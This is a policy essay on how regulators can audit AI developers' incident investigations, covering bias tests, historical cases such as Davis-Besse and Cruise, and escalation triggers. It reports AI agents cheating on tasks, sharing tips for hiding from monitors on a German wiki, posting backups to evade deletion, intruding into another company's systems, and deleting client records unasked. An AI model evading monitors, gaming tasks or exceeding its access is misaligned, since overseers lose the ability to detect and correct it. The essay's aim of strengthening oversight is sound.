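The main student experiment had 153 recruits, 122 of them in the analysed groups. Students who had read about an unsafe worker ended up putting a disproportionate share of the blame on the worker, even after seeing evidence against the tyre. Students who had read about an unsafe tyre split the blame about equally. MacLean attributes the difference to a general tendency to blame people before circumstances, which pulled the second group back towards blaming the worker. Whatever their initial theory, students rated both new pieces of evidence as supporting it.

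That last result should worry an auditor, because those students had considered the contrary evidence. In a real file, that evidence would appear in the list of sources, and a reviewer checking for balance would pass the file. The auditor therefore has to read what the investigators wrote about the evidence against them. If their note on the engineer's ticket reads "consistent with permissions issue" and gives no reason, the investigators probably read the ticket the way the students read their contrary evidence.

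MacLean repeated the exercise with 39 professional investigators from Canadian industry. Background information biased them too, although their reasoning was more sophisticated than the students'. The four groups had only six to 12 members each, too few to establish how large the effect is among professionals. In a separate survey of professionals, 86% thought the best person to investigate an accident already knew something about the people, equipment or job involved. Such knowledge is sometimes relevant, since a retailer that has ignored the manual twice may well have ignored it again. The experiments show only that people can give it more weight than the evidence supports.

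A short lesson on tunnel vision reduced the bias in students who had read about an unsafe worker, but those who had read about an unsafe tyre corrected too far and put too much blame on the worker. The lesson also didn't lead students to think of more explanations. A certificate showing that the developer's investigators have taken a course on bias is therefore weak evidence that they overcame it.

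Dates are the simplest way to check whether an early theory shaped an investigation. The Commission's reporting template asks for a likely cause at the outset, so the file will often contain a dated record of the company's first theory, which the auditor can compare with the searches that followed. If the furniture developer blamed the permissions on 16 March and afterwards searched only the permission settings and the failed deletions, it looked for evidence only in places its theory suggested.

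A stronger test is to run the selection again. The auditor gives a second searcher a plain description of the harm ("the agent deleted client records without being asked"), the dates and the list of log systems, but not the developer's report. The searcher writes a new query, perhaps for every session in which the agent deleted more records than the user had mentioned, and also reads a random sample. The auditor then compares the two sets of sessions. If the new set includes seven successful unwanted deletions that the developer's set lacks, all at retailers whose permissions matched the manual, the auditor can report that the original selection missed seven relevant sessions and that they count against the stated cause, without identifying the true cause.

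This test requires access to all surviving transcripts from the period, not just the entries that a report cites. The developer can run the queries on its own premises while the auditor watches. The test doesn't work if the logs have expired.

### Stopping at a convenient cause

A biased investigation can stop at a convenient cause, one that is easy to fix or someone else's job to fix and that lets everyone go back to work. That cause has evidence behind it and is usually real. The investigation can pass an audit because its file contains a cause, a corrective action and proof that staff completed the action.

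Lundberg et al. (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden about what keeps investigations from the ideal of finding causes first and then fixing them. They report that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", the level at which a remedy is already available. Most of the pressures they describe come from the organisation around the investigator rather than from flawed thinking. An auditor who checks only whether the investigator is prejudiced may therefore miss the effects of organisational pressures such as deadlines.

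The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how long reviewers can keep accepting a convenient cause. The water that cools its reactor contains boric acid. When the water leaks, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind, which can quickly corrode carbon steel under certain conditions. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), staff found boric acid on the lid of the reactor vessel during three successive refuelling shutdowns, in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and each time filed a report in the plant's corrective action system.

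The staff blamed leaking flanges above the lid, a fault with a long history. They found no leaks when they inspected the flanges in 1999, but many staff kept believing the explanation. Meanwhile the acid was clogging equipment throughout the building. Staff cleaned the air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 while the reactor was running. They also had to change the filters on a radiation monitor weekly or even daily instead of monthly. In 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide in the filters, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere.

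The report from the 2000 shutdown should have settled the matter. It described red-brown deposits, an inch and a half thick in one place and an estimated 15 gallons in total, and included photographs. Staff cleaned part of the lid, but the cleaning equipment was removed after a day without anyone consulting the engineer in charge of the job, and the plant kept to its schedule. Some managers knew that deposits remained.

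Several reviewers then had a chance to notice. The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid thoroughly. They told the task force that they had relied on the written report and had not looked at the lid or the videotapes. An NRC inspector stationed at the plant knew about the deposits but did not follow up. He expected the plant to deal with them because he had reviewed its programme for controlling boric acid and thought well of it.

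In February 2001 the NRC inspected the corrective action system for the first time in about two and a half years. The inspectors chose which problems to examine from a list of abbreviated descriptions. The entry for the most important report read: "Inspection of the reactor flange indicated boric acid leakage from the weep holes" (small drainage openings). The full report included the colour, the thickness and the 15 gallons, but the inspectors did not select it.

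On 5 March 2002 workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches beside it that went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressure. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US government summary, attributes the discovery to chance. In 2006 the operating company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in late 2001, when the company was arguing that the plant could safely keep running, and agreed to pay $28 million.

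The NRC task force had the benefit of hindsight and conceded that inspectors could not read every report at a plant that produced thousands a year. It made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. The recommendations included telling inspectors what form of information to screen when they choose their sample. A sample chosen from ticket titles depends on whoever wrote the titles. An auditor of an AI developer can read more than the titles, since few companies will have thousands of tickets about one agent and one kind of failure.

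The trace at Davis-Besse was that staff recorded the same symptom, blamed the same cause and took similar action three times, although an inspection in between had failed to find that cause. An auditor can test for this by reading every earlier record of the same symptom in full and checking whether the stated cause could account for each one. In the furniture case, a deletion at a retailer that had the recommended permissions would be the equivalent of the flanges that didn't leak.

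### Pressure on drafts

An investigator may write down an unwelcome conclusion and then remove it. In the clearest documented example, a regulator believed a report by a bank's consultant.

In 2007 the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi chose and paid PwC to review a year of its dollar payments for breaches of American sanctions. The report was for the regulators. The fullest account is in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), a court filing that gives one side's version. At an interim meeting on 1 May 2008, the regulators asked whether the bank removed identifying details from payment messages. A senior official "emphatically" denied it. Three weeks later the bank showed PwC a written procedure telling staff how to remove those details.

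PwC's team described the procedure in their draft and added that, had they known of it at the start, they "would have used a different approach". They also recommended a forensic investigation. On 13 June the bank's managers demanded that PwC remove the warning. PwC replaced it with a statement that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data and that its method had been appropriate. In *NY regulator announces settlement with PwC*, Protess reports that PwC had originally attributed the conclusion about completeness to the bank. The edit therefore also presented the bank's conclusion as PwC's own.

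The bank's compliance manager also asked PwC, "can you possibly delete this sentence?", and PwC did. PwC changed "Special Instruction" to "Written Instruction", which meant less to a regulator. It removed an English translation of the procedure and a section on punctuation marks that had stopped its filter from detecting some payments. A PwC director wrote internally that raising the completeness of the data "does not do anyone, especially the bank, any good", according to Going Concern's *New York Regulator Didn't Find Statements by Supposed Objective PwC Director*.

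Regulators received the report in June 2008, and the bank described it as objective and methodologically sound. Five years later, the department relied on it to calculate a penalty. Many older payment messages were no longer available, so the bank suggested estimating the total from the one year PwC had reviewed. The estimate was about 28,000 payments worth $100 billion. The bank paid $250 million in June 2013.

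The department learned of the edits soon afterwards. It collected the correspondence and took sworn testimony from eight current and former PwC staff. In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and not to do certain consulting work for New York banks for two years. In November the bank paid another $315 million, as DW reported in *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014). According to the filing, the bank also admitted to misleading the department.

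PwC maintained that its report had disclosed the relevant facts, and the department did not accuse it of breaking the law. Posner (2014), a lawyer who summarised the settlement, warned that the settlement gives only one side and says little about any justification PwC may have had. Reuters' *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi* reports that Deloitte paid $10 million in 2013 to settle similar accusations that it had watered down a report on another bank.

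An auditor who received only the final report would probably have passed it. The payments it listed were real, so the auditor could have traced them to the records. The report also described its method and gave a justification for it. The evidence of bias was in the differences between the drafts and in the emails about them. To justify deleting the warning, the team would have needed to analyse how the stripped messages affected the data. The department's account mentions a meeting but no such analysis.

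According to the Associated Press' *PriceWaterhouseCoopers to pay $25M in bank case*, the settlement also required PwC to set up procedures under which work plans go to the New York regulators and banks consent to independent contact between the consultant and the regulators. A consultant who can contact regulators without asking the client finds it harder to explain later why a warning disappeared. A developer's outside investigators could work on the same terms.

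Pressure also comes from well-meaning colleagues. Staff at hospitals visited by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman said that long chains of approval made reports slower and harder to finish, because people tailored the write-up. An auditor who finds nine reviewers listed on a draft should compare the first version with the last before treating the number of reviewers as a sign of care.

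### Compliance staged for the auditor

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so companies created structures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these structures symbolic because they signalled compliance whether or not they changed how managers treated people. She also found that judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

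Michael Power writes in *The Audit Society* that auditors who can't check the work itself check the company's system for controlling it. He thinks this can go wrong in two ways. The company may keep the system for show, separate from the real work, or staff may reshape their work around whatever the auditor measures.

Both ideas fit AI incidents well, because the published rules are vague and few people know what a good investigation looks like. The hospital survey gives a rough idea of how large the gap between process and practice can be. The ombudsman surveyed 171 complaints managers, and 104 replied. Of those who replied, 96% said their hospital had a process for identifying serious incidents, and 91% said it had an adequate process for finding out why things had gone wrong. The processes presumably existed, yet in the case review, hospitals had recognised only eight of the 28 incidents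 that the ombudsman considered serious. The survey and the review aren't matched hospital by hospital, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

A developer could make a biased investigation look sound by writing its list of rejected explanations after choosing the answer. File histories can reveal this, because they record times automatically and few people think to alter them. If someone created all the entries in one afternoon, a day after a draft report had named a cause, the list played no part in reaching the conclusion. Approvals that arrive two minutes after a 60-page report goes out are also evidence of staging, as are interview notes that repeat the same phrases.

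The auditor should also check whether the review structure has ever changed an investigation. Suppose an independent reviewer has signed off on all 40 of the developer's investigations this year without sending one back. If the reviewer could be expected to object to one report in ten, the chance of no objections in 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The developer may write excellent reports, but the auditor has a reason to interview the reviewer.

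Regulators should publish their criteria but keep the sample secret, so that a company knows the auditor will trace tickets but not which ones. Keeping the criteria secret too would make staging harder, but it would be unfair to judge a company by rules it doesn't know. Auditors should also change their tests from year to year, because if they always check interview lists and never check queries, companies will learn to produce interview lists that pass.

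### Bias that leaves no trace

Most of these tests rely on somebody having acted to produce the bias, for example by amending a scope or deleting a sentence. When the bias comes from an omission, the file may contain no trace of it. If nobody at the furniture developer ever thought that the agent might read "merge" as "delete", no document will show that they dismissed the idea. The auditor can criticise the list of explanations for being short, but honest investigators can produce the same short list as investigators who avoided a subject.

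Interviews don't solve this, because people often can't see their own bias. Nearly all of MacLean's students believed that the safety report had helped their judgment. An investigator who sincerely says that the company's earlier trouble with the retailer made no difference may be mistaken, and the auditor has no document to check the answer against.

Spoken instructions also leave no record. The PwC director expressed his reluctance in emails, but he could have done so by phone. Lawyers and managers who expect a regulator to read their messages have good reason to talk instead, and a successful case built on emails leads other companies to write fewer of them.

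Some evidence is false before it reaches the file. The bank's staff in Tokyo removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages before sending them to New York. An auditor in New York could have matched every message to an exact copy without discovering the removed names. Similarly, a developer that never logged what its agent did between the prompt and the answer has no record of those steps to withhold, and its investigators can truthfully report that they reviewed all the available logs.

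Rules can reduce bias that leaves no trace by requiring investigators to write down choices they would otherwise leave unrecorded. If they must give a reason for every log system they don't search, an auditor can read the reason or report that it is missing. Rules can also require them to record and date their first theory, and to log phone calls in which anyone asks for a change to a draft. Such rules don't help with ideas that never occurred to anyone. They also create more paperwork that a company can write for show, so a regulator should probably limit them to a few important decisions.

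Unlike the other tests, running the selection again doesn't depend on the original investigators having left any sign of their reasons. A new search can find the missing sessions whether someone avoided them, forgot them or never thought of them.

### How much a pass proves

The value of a clean audit depends on how often biased investigations pass. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. No study has measured them for AI developers.

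Assume that 30% of developers' investigations are biased, and that an audit passes 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the biased ones. Out of 1,000 investigations, 700 are sound and 665 of those pass. Of the 300 biased ones, 210 pass. The chance that an investigation is biased, given that it passed, is therefore

210 / (210 + 665) = 0.24.

The audit has lowered the chance of bias from 30% to 24%, which is a modest return on 100 hours of work. Now assume that the auditor also runs the evidence selection again, and that this cuts the pass rate for biased investigations from 70% to 20%. Only 60 biased investigations pass, and the chance becomes

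60 / (60 + 665) ≈ 0.08.

The answer also depends on the share of biased investigations at the start.

| Share biased before the audit | After a pass, file only | After a pass, with the selection run again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% |

If a regulator has good reason to distrust a developer and starts with a 50% estimate that the developer's investigation was biased, the chance of bias is still roughly one in six after the investigation passes the better audit.

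A fail is much more informative than a pass. With the file-only audit, 90 biased investigations and 35 sound ones fail, so 72% of those that fail are biased. A regulator could therefore act on a fail with some confidence but treat a pass as only weak evidence that an investigation was sound.

Repeating the same audit adds little, because two auditors who read the same file with the same checklist tend to miss the same things. If their results were independent, a second pass would lower the chance that the investigation was biased from 24% to about 19%. Since they usually aren't, the true figure would be closer to 24%. The money for a second auditor would be better spent on a different test.

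Running the selection again can also cause sound investigations to fail, because a new search almost always finds something that the first one missed. If the audit failed 15% of sound investigations instead of 5%, an investigation that passed would still have about a 9% chance of being biased, but 105 of the 700 sound investigations would fail instead of 35. The auditor can limit this by first asking the investigators about the new records, and failing the investigation only if the records bear on the conclusion and nobody can explain why they are missing.

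Staging has the opposite effect. If developers learned the file-only audit so well that 90% of biased investigations passed it, a pass would lower the chance of bias only from 30% to 29%, and the regulator would be paying for almost no information. Planted faults would let a regulator estimate the 70%, but not the 30%, because that would require knowing which real investigations were biased.

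## When to go beyond the developer's own file

Repeating the evidence selection can catch a search that missed important sessions, but it still relies on logs that the developer made and kept. People outside the company often have records of the same events, and comparing those records with the developer's file is the easiest step beyond it. The regulator can do this without access to model internals and without deciding the cause. If the accounts conflict, the regulator may need a larger inquiry, and it should decide in advance what conditions would justify one.

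### Who else has a record

A victim's logs are usually the strongest outside evidence, because the victim has no reason to protect the developer, but one victim's logs may not be enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says OpenAI later reported that the July incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. An auditor who compared OpenAI's file only with Hugging Face's logs would have missed four other possible sources. Victims' logs also cover only what reached the victim's systems, and a victim that plans to sue has a motive to interpret them broadly.

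Cloud hosts and website operators also log the connections they receive, so they may be able to date an agent's activity even if the developer recorded nothing. These logs may be hard to get, because the AI Act lets the Commission question a model's provider, while other companies would mostly be answering voluntarily.

Whistleblowers can describe what nobody wrote down, such as a phone call asking for a softer draft. Each sees only part of what happened, and some have grievances. An auditor can use a whistleblower's account to learn which record to ask for, then request a wider class of records to avoid revealing the source. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions a pending American bill that includes support for AI whistleblowers.

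Independent researchers can study whatever agents leave in public, as they did on a German wiki in 2026.

### Agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. ABC Color reported that four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 of the wiki's pages between 11 May and 2 July, and attributed them to 3,103 AI agents. The agents left one another answers and tips for cheating on their tasks and hiding from monitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup.

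None of this evidence is conclusive alone, since anyone can register an account called "OpenAIResearcher". Reuters reported that outside investigators looking for the same agents elsewhere found identical strings of text and similar usernames across sites. They also traced some activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, though so do many other companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the agents as "apparently linked" to OpenAI and records that the company disputed the description of the activity as hacking.

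OpenAI then settled much of the question by confirming the incident, but only after Reuters had reported it. It described the episode as misalignment similar to other cases it had disclosed, and did not say what it had known or when. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that executives had. The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities they tied to OpenAI visited the wiki. They inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down, though the runs might have ended for another reason.

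On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when the report had arrived. A process auditor would want to compare the date of the report with the dates of the first internal ticket about the wiki and the visits recorded in the wiki's server logs. If OpenAI reported in early July, it told its regulator promptly but did not tell the public. If it reported in September, press coverage may have prompted it. The auditor could use the dates to establish which happened without knowing why the agents used the wiki.

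The wiki also shows the limits of checking one file at a time, because OpenAI's file on the Hugging Face intrusion could have met every criterion without mentioning the wiki. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that he and Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

Wider searches by volunteers are less reliable. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group called Swarmchasers that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not tell which company was behind the activity on most of the sites. A regulator should treat such finds as leads. It could send the developer the text strings and times and require it to search its logs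 for them, and the developer would risk a fine if it answered falsely.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

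When Cruise briefed officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings. The presenters played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it, and connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

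NHTSA had a copy of the video within hours of its briefing. Anyone who compared it with the first written report could have seen the omission without deciding why the car had failed to detect the woman. The motor vehicles department depended on NHTSA, so its case better illustrates how outside evidence can expose a gap.

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. A process auditor would have approved of much of the firm's work. It had unlimited access, reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and listed its own limitations. But it could not establish which video Cruise had shown the motor vehicles department, and it interviewed none of the officials who had been in the meetings. A Cruise employee had noted that one remote operator saw and heard "the bumps" and another saw the car pulling over. The firm learned of these operators only after Cruise had cut its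 workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, was also a client of Quinn, the law firm that wrote the report. Quinn quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Yet Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only because General Motors urged it to. Smith also criticised the heavy redactions in an engineering analysis attached to Quinn's report, which hid even the number of cameras on the car.

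The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California still credited the company with a "thorough" internal investigation in its announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

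The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. Companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove that the firm was wrong. But a process audit would probably have passed an inquiry that collected the right facts and interpreted them leniently, and it took outside investigators to bring a criminal charge.

Outside pressure also led Cruise to look beyond the one crash. In its consent order with NHTSA, Cruise stated that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to describe more fully what the driving system had done.

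### Four ways to go further

The smallest step is a blind re-analysis of a sample of the evidence. The regulator gives two analysts the same raw transcripts, mixed with some ordinary sessions and without the developer's report, and asks each to describe independently what the agent did. This tests how the developer interpreted its records, whereas a repeated search tests which records it found. In the furniture case, both analysts might describe eight sessions as the agent deleting one of two accounts to merge them. If the developer had labelled those eight "permission errors", the regulator would have a specific disagreement to raise with the developer.

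This is quick and needs no access to the model, and the regulator doesn't have to announce a cause. It can still be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI gave it the credits, which would be awkward for a regulator. Analysts without the developer's background knowledge also make mistakes. METR's reviewers at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Blinding fails if the analysts have read about the incident in the news.

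A developer can also invite an outside investigator, who may get access that no regulator yet has. METR's staff were at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the July intrusion. But the developer usually sets the terms. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who argues that groups like METR must weigh scrutiny against the risk of losing access. METR's footnote on its drafting choices supports his argument. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared OpenAI's terms to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read the logs. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the investigator, setting the scope and receiving every draft.

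The advantage of a merits review is that the regulator can reach its own conclusion even if the company disagrees. But it is slow. The Cruise prosecution, for example, ended 13 months after the crash. To find out why an AI model behaved as it did, the regulator would usually have to run the model rather than rely on documents alone. It would also take on responsibility for the explanation, and staff might say less to an official who could penalise their employer.

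A standing public board would investigate incidents without regulating anyone. It could build expertise across companies and examine the regulator's own mistakes, which a regulator is badly placed to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents, and points to transport accident boards as examples. The board would cost money even in years with few incidents, compete with AI companies for staff and perhaps take a long time to report. Without power to demand evidence, it would depend on invitations, as METR did.

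### Who argues for what

METR set out its own proposal on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish basic facts. Its review at OpenAI was closer to one of these shorter inquiries.

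GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. It notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation and that California officials considered the Hugging Face intrusion below the state's reporting threshold. An outside investigator would also need the data preservation that GovAI recommends.

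Two proposals in Congress would create boards to review incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, a bill by Senator Ed Markey (D-MA) would set up a five-member board with subpoena power, public reports and an anonymous channel for reporting near misses. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R) and Ritchie Torres (D) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would place a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its reviews would not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. That should make witnesses more candid, but the article mentions only rules on access to information, not subpoena power.

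ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its selection criteria. Both boards would deal mainly with cyber incidents, so neither would probably look at the furniture retailer's deletions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, developers of the most capable models would report safety incidents and submit to review by private "independent verification organizations", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, in the June draft behind the bill, a federal centre would certify these organisations to audit compliance with transparency rules, and large developers would have to retain one. This resembles a process audit more than an independent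 investigation, and the developer would be its auditor's client.

CBS News reported in September that OpenAI supports the audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that give the public more protection, but had not yet published the text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a new market of private assessors is needed. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers, the government could do assessments faster and more independently.

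Any of these bills may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. Congressional committees can demand documents without a new law, but they choose cases for political reasons and rarely have the staff to read a thousand transcripts.

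### Punishment, disclosure and safe harbours

Some experts worry that tougher investigations would leave regulators knowing less. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, argues that policy should aim above all for fast disclosure and shared repair. He told Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they feared automatic punishment or shutdown. The concern is reasonable, since a developer's own staff are often the only people who know an incident has happened. But OpenAI kept quiet publicly about the wiki at a time when, by Nolan's account, no American law required it to disclose the incident, so fear of penalties cannot explain every case of nondisclosure.

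Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, draws a comparison with product recalls, where companies need both a reason to come forward and credible consequences if they don't. A safe harbour is meant to provide the reason by shielding a company from some legal consequences if it reports. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining the protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that auditors approved by the regulator could help detect it. Without process audits, a company could claim the protection for a report that omitted the worst facts.

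The Institute for Security and Technology takes a harder line. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. The disagreement narrows if the protection covers the report but not the harm. A regulator could promise not to fine a company over facts it disclosed on time, while leaving victims free to sue, so the furniture retailer could still claim for its 4,000 lost records. The company would lose the protection if it knowingly left out an important fact.

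Cruise would have lost such a safe harbour, because NHTSA and the prosecutors penalised it for omissions in its reports, not for the crash. The safe harbour would not remove all caution, since an honest report still gives plaintiffs useful facts. A company that mainly fears lawsuits may see little benefit in it.

### Triggers for escalation

A regulator that decides case by case when to escalate will face accusations of favouritism, and companies will lobby it each time. No regulator has adopted the triggers proposed below.

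| Trigger | Condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | After the first credible report of harm, the developer lost records it had a duty to keep, and a main conclusion depends on them | Blind re-analysis of what survives, together with the victim's logs |
| Narrowed scope | The scope leaves out a customer, system or date on which the company already had a complaint or alert, and gives no dated reason | The regulator sets the scope for a further inquiry |
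| Conflict with outside evidence | Two independent outside records contradict a central statement, and the developer cannot explain this within 14 days | Merits review of the disputed point |
| Known fact left out | Staff handling the incident knew an important fact, and the company omitted it from its next scheduled report | Merits review of the company's reporting |
| Severity | Someone dies or suffers serious injury, or an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission | Independent investigation from the start |

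Every trigger is open to two objections. The regulator may spend effort on cases that don't deserve it, and companies may learn to avoid setting the trigger off.

The trigger for missing records carries little risk of overreach because it excludes logs that expired before anyone reported harm. Avoidance is the bigger problem, since a developer could largely escape the trigger by logging almost nothing, while a careful developer that mislaid a single file could face a re-analysis. The trigger therefore needs a legal minimum for what developers must record and keep, as GovAI recommends. Until one exists, a regulator should count only losses that break a commitment the developer has made.

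Investigators often narrow a scope for good reasons, such as an urgent repair. Giving a dated reason takes them a few minutes, and escalation follows only if they gave none. A company could get around a comparison with earlier drafts by choosing a narrow scope on the first day, so the condition compares the scope with complaints and alerts instead. The company could also supply an empty reason, such as "out of scope for operational reasons", so an official would have to judge whether the reason makes sense, and this trigger can't be fully automatic.

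Outside evidence can be wrong or forged, and a rival could plant posts under a developer's name. Requiring two independent records, such as a wiki's edit history and a cloud provider's connection logs, makes forgery harder. Requiring the evidence to concern a central statement in the developer's file keeps a regulator from reopening a case over a minor timing error. Developers would probably try to avoid such checks with contracts that forbid customers to share logs. Lawmakers could make those clauses unenforceable against a regulator.

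The trigger for omitted facts needs some tolerance, because early reports are incomplete by design. Cruise's one-day report would not have set it off, but the ten-day report would have. Companies might try to avoid the trigger by keeping report writers away from the people who know the facts, so it covers what anyone handling the incident knew. At Cruise, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging.

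Severity is the simplest trigger, but its threshold is also the easiest to set too low. The Decoder reports that METR's review of four companies' internal agents documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. If a regulator investigated that many in a year, with three people spending two months on each, it would need 22 full-time investigators, equal to more than half of the AI Office's AI safety staff. Limiting the trigger to harm outside the company would exclude many of these cases.

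Companies would have a reason to understate how serious an incident was, so the severity trigger relies on facts that outsiders can observe. They might also describe a run as a test. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, would cover only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test. The trigger should have no exception for tests once an agent has reached someone else's systems.

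The furniture case would meet two triggers, one because the developer lost February's logs in breach of its own framework and one because it narrowed the investigation's scope after a second customer complained. The regulator would order a re-analysis of the surviving logs and an inquiry covering both customers. It would not begin a merits review unless the retailer's database log or the new inquiry contradicted the developer's account.

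The regulator needs some constraint too, since it may prefer not to confront a large company. If a trigger applies and the regulator takes no further step, it should publish its reasons. It should also re-analyse a few randomly chosen investigations that passed their audits and set off no trigger. If 24% of such investigations were biased, as in the worked figures for an audit of the file alone, a random sample of 12 would include at least one biased investigation about 96% of the time (1 − 0.76¹²). The re-analysts might not recognise the bias, but a developer that had learned to avoid every trigger could no longer be sure of avoiding re-analysis.
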